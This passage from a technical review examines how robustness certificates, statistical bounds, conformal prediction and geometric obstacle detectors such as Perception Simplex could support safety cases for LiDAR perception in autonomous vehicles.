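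FRNet had the best mean IoU on the original classes, 66.0%, but with merged labels it scored only 55.6% for living beings, compared with 83.5% for MinkowskiNet. No certificate for FRNet could guarantee more than 55.6% for that group, even with no perturbation. The evaluation used merged labels only on clean scans, so it doesn't show how often corruption makes a model label a person as road and how often it causes a less serious error, such as labeling a cyclist as a motorcyclist.

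Attacks on segmentation networks are informative only if they perturb the input in the format the network processes. According to *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025), perturbations computed on 3D points often lose their effect when the network converts the scan to a range image. *LiDAR-SHIELD* attacks the range image directly.

### What training recovers

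In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained smaller versions of SECOND and PointRCNN on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans. The corruptions included rain, snow, noise, and added or missing points. The table shows average precision for cars on the ONCE driving dataset.

| Detector and distance | Original, clean | Original, corrupted | Retrained, corrupted | Share of the loss recovered |
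|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND, up to 30 m | 85.2% | 55.3% | 72.5% | 58% |
| SECOND, 30 to 50 m | 67.0% | 31.3% | 41.9% | 30% |
| SECOND, beyond 50 m | 54.0% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 14% |
| PointRCNN, up to 30 m | 73.8% | 49.6% | 64.6% | 62% |
| PointRCNN, 30 to 50 m | 39.8% | 17.9% | 24.4% | 30% |
| PointRCNN, beyond 50 m | 17.7% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0% |

Training recovered more than half of the loss for near cars and little or nothing beyond 50 m. Han and colleagues suggest that training can't replace missing measurements, which would affect distant cars most. Retraining the full-size detectors on the same mixture worked about as well, so most of the gain probably comes from the corrupted scans rather than the new training order or the smaller networks.

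The test favoured training because it used the same six corruption types, at the same severity, as the training data. The results also don't show whether training would help against an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation.

The smaller networks are faster, but still too slow to make smoothing practical. On KITTI, the new SECOND took 11.8 ms per scan on a desktop graphics card, down from 12.7 ms. Running one scan at a time, it could process eight noisy copies in the 100 ms before the next scan arrives. Even 100 copies would take more than a second.

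## What a vehicle's safety case would need from a certified detector

Attack and corruption tests put an upper limit on what a detector can guarantee, but the guarantee a vehicle needs depends on its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole vehicle into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test, an analysis or a proof to support it. A certificate can support one of these claims if the claim has the right form.

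### From a crash to a run of missed detections

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through an example with PointPillars. A vehicle drives through a small city at up to 40 km/h, its LiDAR scans ten times per second, and the hazard is hitting a stopped car ahead. To brake comfortably from 40 km/h and stop 4 m short, the vehicle must start braking 34.7 m from the car. Stopping takes about 55 scans.

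A single missed detection does no harm, because a tracker keeps a record of the other car and predicts its position. The tracker drops the car only after nine consecutive misses. The vehicle then stops braking and, in the worst case, accelerates. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that 0.48 seconds of this can be enough to make a crash unavoidable. That is five frames, so a crash takes at least 14 missed detections, nine to drop the car and five more to make the crash unavoidable.

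The number of misses needed to cause a crash depends on the brakes as well as the detector. The example vehicle can't brake harder than 2.86 m/s². At 7 m/s², which most cars can reach on a dry road, the same calculation gives about 0.9 seconds, and a crash would take at least 18 misses.

To bound the crash rate, Salay and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- the share of frames that end an approach to a stopped car, which is 0.0022 if there is one every 500 m
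- the probability that an approach contains at least 14 misses
- the probability that those misses cause a crash, which they cautiously set to 1

For the second quantity, they counted how often PointPillars missed the car ahead in the KITTI data. The rate was 5.2% in 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% in 67 crowded ones. A margin for sampling error raised these to 6.7% and 11.0%. If each frame is missed independently with probability p, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

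Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 14 to 55.

This gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Weighting these by how often each kind of scene occurs gives about 1 in 10,000 approaches, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

The last figure looks small because a frame lasts only a tenth of a second. At one crash per 10,000 approaches and one approach every 500 m, the vehicle would crash once every 5,000 km. Without the margin for sampling error, the same formula gives one crash every 850,000 km. Most of the difference comes from having only 67 crowded frames.

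The assumption of independent misses is a more serious problem. Salay and colleagues concede that it fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later frame too. If one stopped car in 1,000 went undetected in every frame by PointPillars and every other system, the vehicle would crash every 500 km, ten times as often as the bound allows.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the example with a camera detector and obtains a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, equivalent to a crash about every 2 km. The paper assumes that every missed stopped car leads to a crash, so the real rate is probably much lower, but a bound this loose is useless in a safety case.

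Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, from an acceptable failure rate to a requirement on the detector. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers an aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs on the ground. The safety target allows missed signs to disable the warning in at most 4 of 10,000 flights, or 2 in 10,000 per sign if each flight passes two signs. The system decides from 12 successive images. If it needed six detections to confirm a sign, and misses were independent from image to image, the detector could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the target.

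### A property that a certificate could support

A certificate for the stopped car can require at least one detection in every nine consecutive frames, which is simpler than counting 14 misses. This is enough to prevent the hazard because the tracker drops the car only after nine consecutive misses. The condition depends on two of the detector properties defined earlier, presence and distance.

| Part of the property | Requirement |
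|---|---|
| Object | the nearest stopped car in the vehicle's path |
| Region | from 34.7 m ahead to the stopping point 4 m away |
| Output | a final box of class "car", above the score threshold, that the tracker matches to this car |
| Distance | the box starts at most 1 m beyond the car's rear |
| Frames | at least one in every nine consecutive frames |
| Perturbations | a stated set for each frame, such as every return moving by up to 1 cm |

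The distance limit replaces Salay and colleagues' assumption that the detector locates every detected car correctly. A 1 m error leaves 3 m of the 4 m gap. An IoU certificate at 0.7 would allow a 1.35 m error for a 4.5 m car, which is also acceptable here.

Certifying at least one frame in every nine is far easier than certifying every frame. If each frame independently had a 70% chance of being certified, only about one approach in 1,500 would contain nine consecutive uncertified frames. Per-frame certificates are sufficient, even if an attacker chooses a different perturbation for each frame. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) provides a formal logic for requirements that span several frames, such as the requirement that an approaching car in the current frame was also present in the previous one.

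The region would have to grow quickly with speed. At 100 km/h, the same comfortable braking would start 196 m from the car, beyond the 120 m range of the HDL-64E sensor.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 26262 covers vehicle hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. ISO 21448 therefore applies when a working detector misses a stopped car. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers should reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A certificate can help with small variations of a known scenario but can't identify unknown scenarios.

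AMLAS, a guidance framework from the University of York, describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learned component in six stages. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) argues that the performance and robustness requirements set in the second stage should be stated together. In its example, a vehicle 50 m from a crossing must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near the crossing under every condition in a defined set. A certificate has the same form, with the perturbation set as the set of conditions.

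UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but leaves developers to choose and justify their evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar principles to AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument covering the AI system's requirements, data, design, testing and operation. Neither requires a formal robustness certificate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends that independent testers verify the model before deployment and include formal tests "where possible".

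Regulators are making the safety case a legal requirement. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case. As of early December 2026, the rules are probably not yet in force. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible working party expects them to take effect in January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote.

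The forum adopted the same text under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals, while the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. China has published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft and how it might relate to domestic rules. EU law already requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk (EUR-Lex).

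The UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. They don't set a pass mark for detectors, so a manufacturer could submit robustness certificates as evidence but would have to explain what the certificates contribute to the safety argument. The details are still developing, and a UN working group has the safety-case provisions on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

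### From certified frames to a failure rate

Certificates of correctness apply to frames that someone has already recorded and labelled. When the vehicle travels at 40 km/h, a stationary car shifts by 1.11 m relative to the sensor between scans, so the next scan is far outside a perturbation set that lets each return move by 1 cm. The vehicle could compute a new certificate for that scan, but without a label it could only prove that the output is stable, not that it is correct.

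Statistics can connect the labelled frames to future driving. Suppose engineers draw n approaches independently from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and the detector satisfies the property in every one. If the true failure rate were r, a result this good would have a probability of (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing a rate of at most one in a million takes three million approaches without a failure, or 1.5 million km of driving with an approach every 500 m.

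Certificates make each test stricter, but they don't reduce this number. An ordinary test checks one sequence of scans, while a certified test covers every permitted perturbation of that sequence. But a missing proof also counts as a failure, even if the detector is robust. Current experiments are far too small for such a claim. Even if all 62 simulated scenes in COMMIT had certificates, the share of similar scenes without one could still be as high as about 5%. Since the scenes come from only 15 places, counting places may be fairer, which raises the limit to 18%.

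The frames of one approach are correlated because they show the same car in the same weather through the same sensor. Counting frames instead of approaches would therefore make the task look much easier than it is, since 55,000 approaches contain three million frames. A standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 55 and ρ = 0.5, the 55 frames count as about two independent ones. Pai points out that a trained network always gives the same response to the same input, so its errors are systematic. A network that misses an unusual trailer in one scan will probably miss it in the next, very similar scan.

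### Conformal box intervals

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for new frames directly. The method measures a finished detector's errors on a set of labelled calibration frames and adds a margin large enough to cover most of them. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, apply it to boxes in camera images. If the detector predicts f(x) for one coordinate, the interval is

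f(x) − q to f(x) + q,

where q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration errors. The interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration frames and the new frame are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint distribution. An image box has four coordinates, so each may fail with a probability of α/4. A LiDAR box has seven numbers, and each would get α/7.

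A single q gives easy and difficult objects the same margin, so Ries and colleagues also scale the margins by the detector's uncertainty estimate for each box. On three driving datasets, this scaling improved IoU by up to 19% without reducing coverage.

The guarantee holds only on average over all objects. If 90% of objects are easy and their intervals contain the true value 99% of the time, the average is still 95% even when the intervals for the other 10% do so only 59% of the time. That 10% might include most of the distant cyclists. Ries and colleagues found that calibrating each class separately improved coverage.

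An interval around a predicted box also doesn't cover objects that the detector misses. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calibrating the score threshold first and then the box margins. The method limits the average loss on new images, where the loss can be the share of objects that the detector misses. With n calibration images and a loss between 0 and 1, the limit can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million needs about a million labelled images.

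It also doesn't protect against an attacker, whose perturbed scans don't come from the same distribution as the calibration frames. Certificates could provide that protection if an engineer replaced each calibration frame's ordinary error with a certified upper bound on the error over the whole perturbation set, then chose q as before. The resulting interval would hold for a new frame with probability at least 1 − α, even after the worst permitted perturbation, and the vehicle wouldn't have to compute certificates while driving.

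Nobody seems to have tried this for LiDAR boxes, and current certificates are too weak for it. Any calibration object without a certificate counts as having infinite error, so q is infinite if more than a fraction α of the calibration objects lack certificates.

### Matching perturbations to physical causes

A safety case also has to explain why its perturbation set represents something that can happen on the road. Shahbeigi and colleagues start from a list of camera faults in five groups: differences between individual sensors, ageing, wear and damage in use, the environment, and interference from other systems. After removing impossible combinations, they count 252 situations within the groups. Combining these across all five groups would give about 81 million. A certificate that covers a continuous range of faults could replace many separate tests.

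The table applies the same approach to LiDAR and lists the closest certificate for each cause.

| Physical cause | Effect on the scan | Closest certificate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range noise | returns move by centimetres along their beams | interval bounds for PointNet, smoothed part labels | proofs for a complete scan and detector |
| Tilted or slipped sensor | the whole scan rotates or shifts | rotation and translation certificates for single objects | a limit on how far the boxes move relative to the vehicle |
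| Rain, fog or snow | returns disappear, and false ones appear | voting methods for added and deleted points | tolerance of more than a few changes to a small object |
| Partial occlusion | returns from the hidden part move to the nearer object | deletion certificates for single objects | perturbation sets that follow the sensor's lines of sight |
| Spoofing with a laser | an attacker adds, moves or removes returns | voting methods for changed points | a limit that matches what the attacker's equipment can do |
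| Car ahead turns or changes distance | the car's returns move together | COMMIT's smoothed detectors | real scenes, several objects, and beams that hit or miss the car |
| Unfamiliar type of vehicle | no small change to a known scan produces it | none | a definition of the permitted changes |

None of these certificates covers a complete LiDAR detector on real scans. COMMIT is the closest match to the stopped-car property because it certifies detectors over a range of distances, but those distances run only from 10 to 15 m, about a sixth of the approach.

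A larger set isn't always safer. If the set includes fog so dense that the stopped car has no returns, no certificate is possible, and the safety case has to cover fog another way, such as by requiring the vehicle to slow down or not drive.

### Running time, false alarms and deployed code

Bound propagation runs entirely before deployment, but smoothing delays detection while the vehicle is moving. Even with Han and colleagues' smaller version of SECOND, a vehicle at 40 km/h would travel 131 m while the detector processed 1,000 noisy copies of a scan one at a time. Finishing within the 100 ms before the next scan would take at least 118 graphics cards.

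A safety case must also limit false alarms. A LiDAR that scans ten times per second produces 36,000 scans per hour. If a false box appeared in the vehicle's path in one of every 10,000 scans, and a single box triggered braking, the vehicle would brake without reason 3.6 times an hour. Lowering the score threshold makes it easier to certify that the detector reports a car, but also produces more false boxes. A tracker that waits for several consecutive detections reduces false alarms but responds more slowly to real cars.

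A vehicle that trusted only certified outputs would reject far too many scans at current certified accuracies. Salvi and colleagues tested monitors designed to recognize when a camera detector is unreliable, and found the same trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. The monitor that caught the largest share of hazardous misses, about 85%, also raised false alarms on 77% of the images. Their own monitor raised false alarms on only 3%, but it caught none of the hazardous misses.

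The proof must also apply to the program that runs in the vehicle. Many automotive computers run networks with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time and power. In the usual 16-bit format, numbers between 32 and 64 are spaced 1/32 apart, so storing a coordinate of about 35 m can move the point by up to 1.6 cm, which is more than a 1 cm certificate covers. Engineers would have to prove the property for the rounded program or add a proven limit on the rounding error to the certificate's margin. They would also have to certify any retrained network from scratch and, after changing the compiler or graphics card, at least recheck the rounding limit.

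### How much of the risk certificates address

Salay and colleagues follow a principle from the computer scientist John Rushby that every internal step of a safety case should be a deduction, with generalization from test results only at the lowest level. A certificate fits this structure well because it replaces a claim such as "the detector survived our attacks" with a proof for each tested frame. The remaining uncertainty is whether the tested frames represent what the vehicle will encounter on the road.

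Proofs are also valuable where driving statistics don't apply. Millions of kilometres driven without a spoofing attack provide no evidence of how the detector would respond to one, and an attacker can repeat any attack that works. A certificate covers every perturbation in its set, including those that rarely occur in normal traffic. This also matters for sensor miscalibration, which might affect only one vehicle in 10,000 but every scan that vehicle takes.

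The stopped-car example suggests that small perturbations cause only a minor share of the risk. PointPillars missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames without any attack or added noise. Those frames can't have certificates because the output is already wrong. More test data would strengthen the safety argument more than proofs would. If Salay and colleagues had tested 1,479 crowded frames instead of 67 and found the same miss rate, their bound on the crash rate would have improved from one crash every 5,000 km to one every 44,000 km.

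Certificates also can't help when the detector never recognizes an unusual vehicle, a failure that Salay and colleagues' independence assumption leaves out. Addressing it requires better training data, other sensors or a separate geometric check for obstacles. The sceptical view therefore seems right at present for ordinary driving. Certificates deserve a larger place in the security part of the safety case, where a manufacturer could claim that no attack within a stated limit makes the tracker lose a stopped car in any of the recorded approaches.

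## Guaranteeing obstacle detection with a geometric algorithm

Engineers can also catch vehicles that a learned detector misses by running a much simpler program beside it that detects only obstacles. They can then prove what the simple program detects and leave the learned detector uncertified. This guarantee is weaker than a box certificate because it establishes only that something solid is in the way, not what it is or where it ends.

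### Separating obstacles from the road

Depth Clustering, which Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss describe in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, works on the scan's range image and has no learned weights.

1. In each column of the image, which holds the returns from one direction, the algorithm takes the lowest return to be road.
2. Moving upwards, it computes the slope between each return and the one below, arctan(Δz/Δx), where Δz is their difference in height and Δx their difference in horizontal distance.
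3. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, such as 10°, it marks that return and all those above it in the column as obstacle.
4. It groups neighbouring obstacle returns into objects and draws a box around each.

A flat road has a slope of 0° and the back of a lorry has a slope of 90°, so the change is easy to find if enough beams hit the lorry.

### The smallest obstacle that is always found

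Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, work out when step 3 must succeed. In the simplest case, the road is flat and the obstacle has a vertical face at distance D. If two beams hit the face, the slope between their returns is 90°. The slope has risen from 0° to 90° in two changes, so at least one change is 45° or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the face, the slope runs from the last return on the road to the return on the face, and it may be too gentle for the algorithm to detect.

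The hardest obstacle to find is therefore one that a single beam hits near the bottom and that ends just below the next beam. Let H be the height of the sensor, α the threshold and s the vertical gap between beams at distance D, which is roughly D times the angle between beams in radians. If a beam hits the obstacle at height h, the beam below reaches the road about (s − h)·D/H in front of it. The slope exceeds the threshold only if h is greater than s·k/(1 + k), where k = D·tan α/H. An obstacle hit just below that height must also reach the next beam, which is s higher. For closely spaced beams, the theorem therefore guarantees detection above a height of about

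h_min = s · (1 + 2k)/(1 + k).

This is always between one and two beam gaps, so closer beams help much more than a lower threshold.

The sensor in the Waymo driving dataset is 2.18 m above the road and has 64 beams spread over 20°. If the beams were evenly spaced, the minimum height for guaranteed detection would be 0.18 m at 20 m and 0.77 m at 75 m. With that spacing, a person lying on the road, perhaps 30 cm tall, would be guaranteed detection only within about 31 m. Using the sensor's actual beam angles, Bansal and colleagues found a minimum below 0.5 m at every distance up to 75 m, probably because the beams are closer together near the horizon. The 0.5 m limit also holds for faces that slope at 60° and for objects whose underside is 27 cm above the road.

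The analysis also covers errors in the measured distances, so it provides a worst-case certificate, which LiDAR detectors lack. Suppose an obstacle at 40 m produces only two returns, 22 cm apart in height. If each distance is wrong by 2 cm, the slope between them falls from 90° to about 80° at worst. Hiding the obstacle would take errors of about 25 cm in opposite directions. By comparison, an attack that moved points by up to 10 cm destroyed nearly all of PointPillars' accuracy, although it could move them in any direction.

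### Tests on real scans

The proof stops at step 3, so only tests support the grouping step. Bansal and colleagues ran the whole algorithm on 16 clear-weather Waymo scenes. They counted an obstacle as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of its width as seen from the vehicle and overestimated its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, 7,402 met these criteria. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed no obstacles. They attributed 153 of these cases to labels that were larger than the object and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into several boxes.

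The result is encouraging, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement for about 2% of the obstacles, and the obstacles come from only 16 scenes. Even with no failures in those scenes, up to 17% of similar scenes could contain a failure, at 95% confidence.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the algorithm to supervise a complete self-driving system. The learned software drives, while a safety layer compares the software's detections with those of Depth Clustering. If the software has missed an obstacle that the vehicle could hit, the safety layer brakes.

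This prevents a collision only if the vehicle can stop within the guaranteed detection range. Let D now be the available stopping distance, a the braking deceleration and L the delay before braking starts. The highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

(The paper prints the last term inside the square root, where its units don't match.) For an obstacle 0.75 m high, representing the back of a car, Bansal and colleagues obtain a speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That implies a guaranteed detection range of about 21 m, although the simulated 32-beam sensor can measure up to 100 m. The approximate formula for h_min gives about 20 m for the same sensor.

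The speed limit is slightly too high. It is based on a delay of 10 ms, but the safety layer's two components took up to 38 ms and 10 ms in the tests, not counting the wait for new data. The safety margin is also only 10 cm, while the detection criterion allows an obstacle at 21 m to appear 1.15 m too far away. With a margin of 1.15 m, a computing delay of 48 ms and a wait of up to 100 ms for the next scan, the limit would be about 58 km/h. Braking has a larger effect, since changing only the assumed deceleration from 7.5 m/s² to the 2.86 m/s² of the stopped-car example would lower the original limit to 39 km/h.

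The simulations used Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a vehicle in its path. They covered eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and ten distances from 10 to 100 m, with ten runs of each combination in three configurations:

- Apollo drove without the safety layer.
- The vehicle braked from the first moment, as an ideal reference.
- The safety layer was active, but the researchers deleted the obstacle from Apollo's detections.

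The safety layer did as well as the ideal reference at starting speeds below the limit, but had more collisions above it. The results agree with the theorem but don't test it closely, because the fastest start below the limit was 15 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 15 m, which leaves about 6 m of the guaranteed range unused.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem for the complete system covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The safety layer also uses the grouping and noise-filtering steps, which reduce false alarms but have no proof, so they could in principle discard an obstacle that step 3 found.

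The guarantee also requires every beam that hits something solid within range to produce a valid return. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can violate this assumption, and so can a laser attack that suppresses returns. For bad weather, Bansal and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, dividing the sensor's range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog. A 100 m sensor would then reach 10 m in haze, which allows a speed of about 44 km/h with hard braking. In dense fog it would reach 1 m, and the guarantee would disappear, because the algorithm needs a return from the road in front of the obstacle and the simulated sensor's lowest beam reaches the road only at 3.9 m.

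The safety layer also corrects only missed detections. In the paper's example, a deer jumps in front of the vehicle and the safety layer brakes. As soon as the learned detector reports the deer, the safety layer releases the brake, even if the vehicle then hits the animal. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving or stopping in traffic, and the safety layer can't determine which is safer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a planner that ignores a correctly detected car.

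### Is it enough to know that something is there?

Bansal and colleagues argue that collision avoidance doesn't require object classes, because whether a vehicle reaches its destination without a collision depends only on the total area that obstacles occupy at each moment. They also point to four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

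The argument works for a stopped truck, but it assumes that the area obstacles will occupy in the future is already known. A pedestrian and a post at the kerb may occupy the same area now, but the pedestrian could walk into the road. Perception Simplex therefore considers everywhere an obstacle could go, given its speed and maximum acceleration. If the speed is unknown, Bansal and colleagues say the system must assume a high one, which would make it brake for many objects that never move.

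Even a stationary object may not justify braking. A speed bump that rises 10 cm over half a metre has a slope of 11°, above the 10° threshold. A learned detector need not report a speed bump as an object, so the safety layer could treat it as a missed obstacle. The tests on Waymo scans counted only missed obstacles, so they did not measure the false alarm rate.

### The cost of false braking

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in the CARLA simulator. They made a learned driving system miss a parked obstacle, either in its own lane or nearby in the next one, and ran each case ten times. Their new design uses the learned system's lane boundaries. It brakes for missed obstacles in the vehicle's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes.

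| System | Obstacle in the same lane | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | collided every time | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | stopped every time | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | stopped every time | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Perception Simplex stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine of ten runs. The test was designed to provoke such stops, and each run ended once the vehicle had stopped, so the figure isn't a false alarm rate for normal driving. Still, it shows why a manufacturer might hesitate to install the system. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the missed obstacle's location to the planner, and the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs instead of making an emergency stop.

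However, using the lane boundaries weakens the protection. If the learned system misses a stopped car and also misplaces the lane boundary, the safety layer may release the throttle without braking when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that when both functions fail, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex. They exclude this case from the guarantee and assume that lane and obstacle detection are independent. That assumption is doubtful in their test system because one network produces both outputs, and an unfamiliar scene could cause errors in both.

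### Perception contracts

A perception contract keeps the learned detector in control and connects its errors to a safety proof for the controller. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M from the vehicle's true state x to the set of outputs that the perception system might produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance means that the actual output always lies in M(x), in every environment the contract covers.
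- Correctness means that the controller keeps the vehicle within a set of safe states for every output in M(x).

While driving, the vehicle knows the perception output but not the true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to infer which true states could have produced that output. Suppose perception errors never exceed 2 m and the detector reports a car 20 m ahead. The true distance is then between 18 and 22 m, and the controller acts as if it were 18 m. The vehicle provably stays safe if the contract conforms, the controller would be safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in one state is also safe in less risky states.

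They tested this on a simulated car that uses cameras to follow another vehicle, across three tracks, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With learned perception, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, and the correction made 33 of those safe. Completion times were on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to broken conformance. The theorem's main assumption is that the contract contains the true state, but their contract, learned from about 5,000 examples, did so for only 91.2% of the test data. The results also depended on the controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe cases safe with one controller but only six of 15 with another. A certified limit on a detector's distance error could replace the learned contract, but only for the scans and perturbations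 that the certificate covers.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, instead estimate the error limit statistically for a 3D box detector on a walking robot. In each of about 400 calibration rooms, they find how much the predicted boxes must grow to enclose every obstacle from all sampled robot positions. They then enlarge the boxes by an amount that is enough in nearly all of these rooms. Combined with a safe planner, the enlarged boxes limit the share of new rooms in which the robot collides.

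With 400 calibration rooms and 99% confidence, the method can't guarantee a failure rate below about 1.1%. It also assumes that obstacles don't move, which would be false on a busy street, and that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms.
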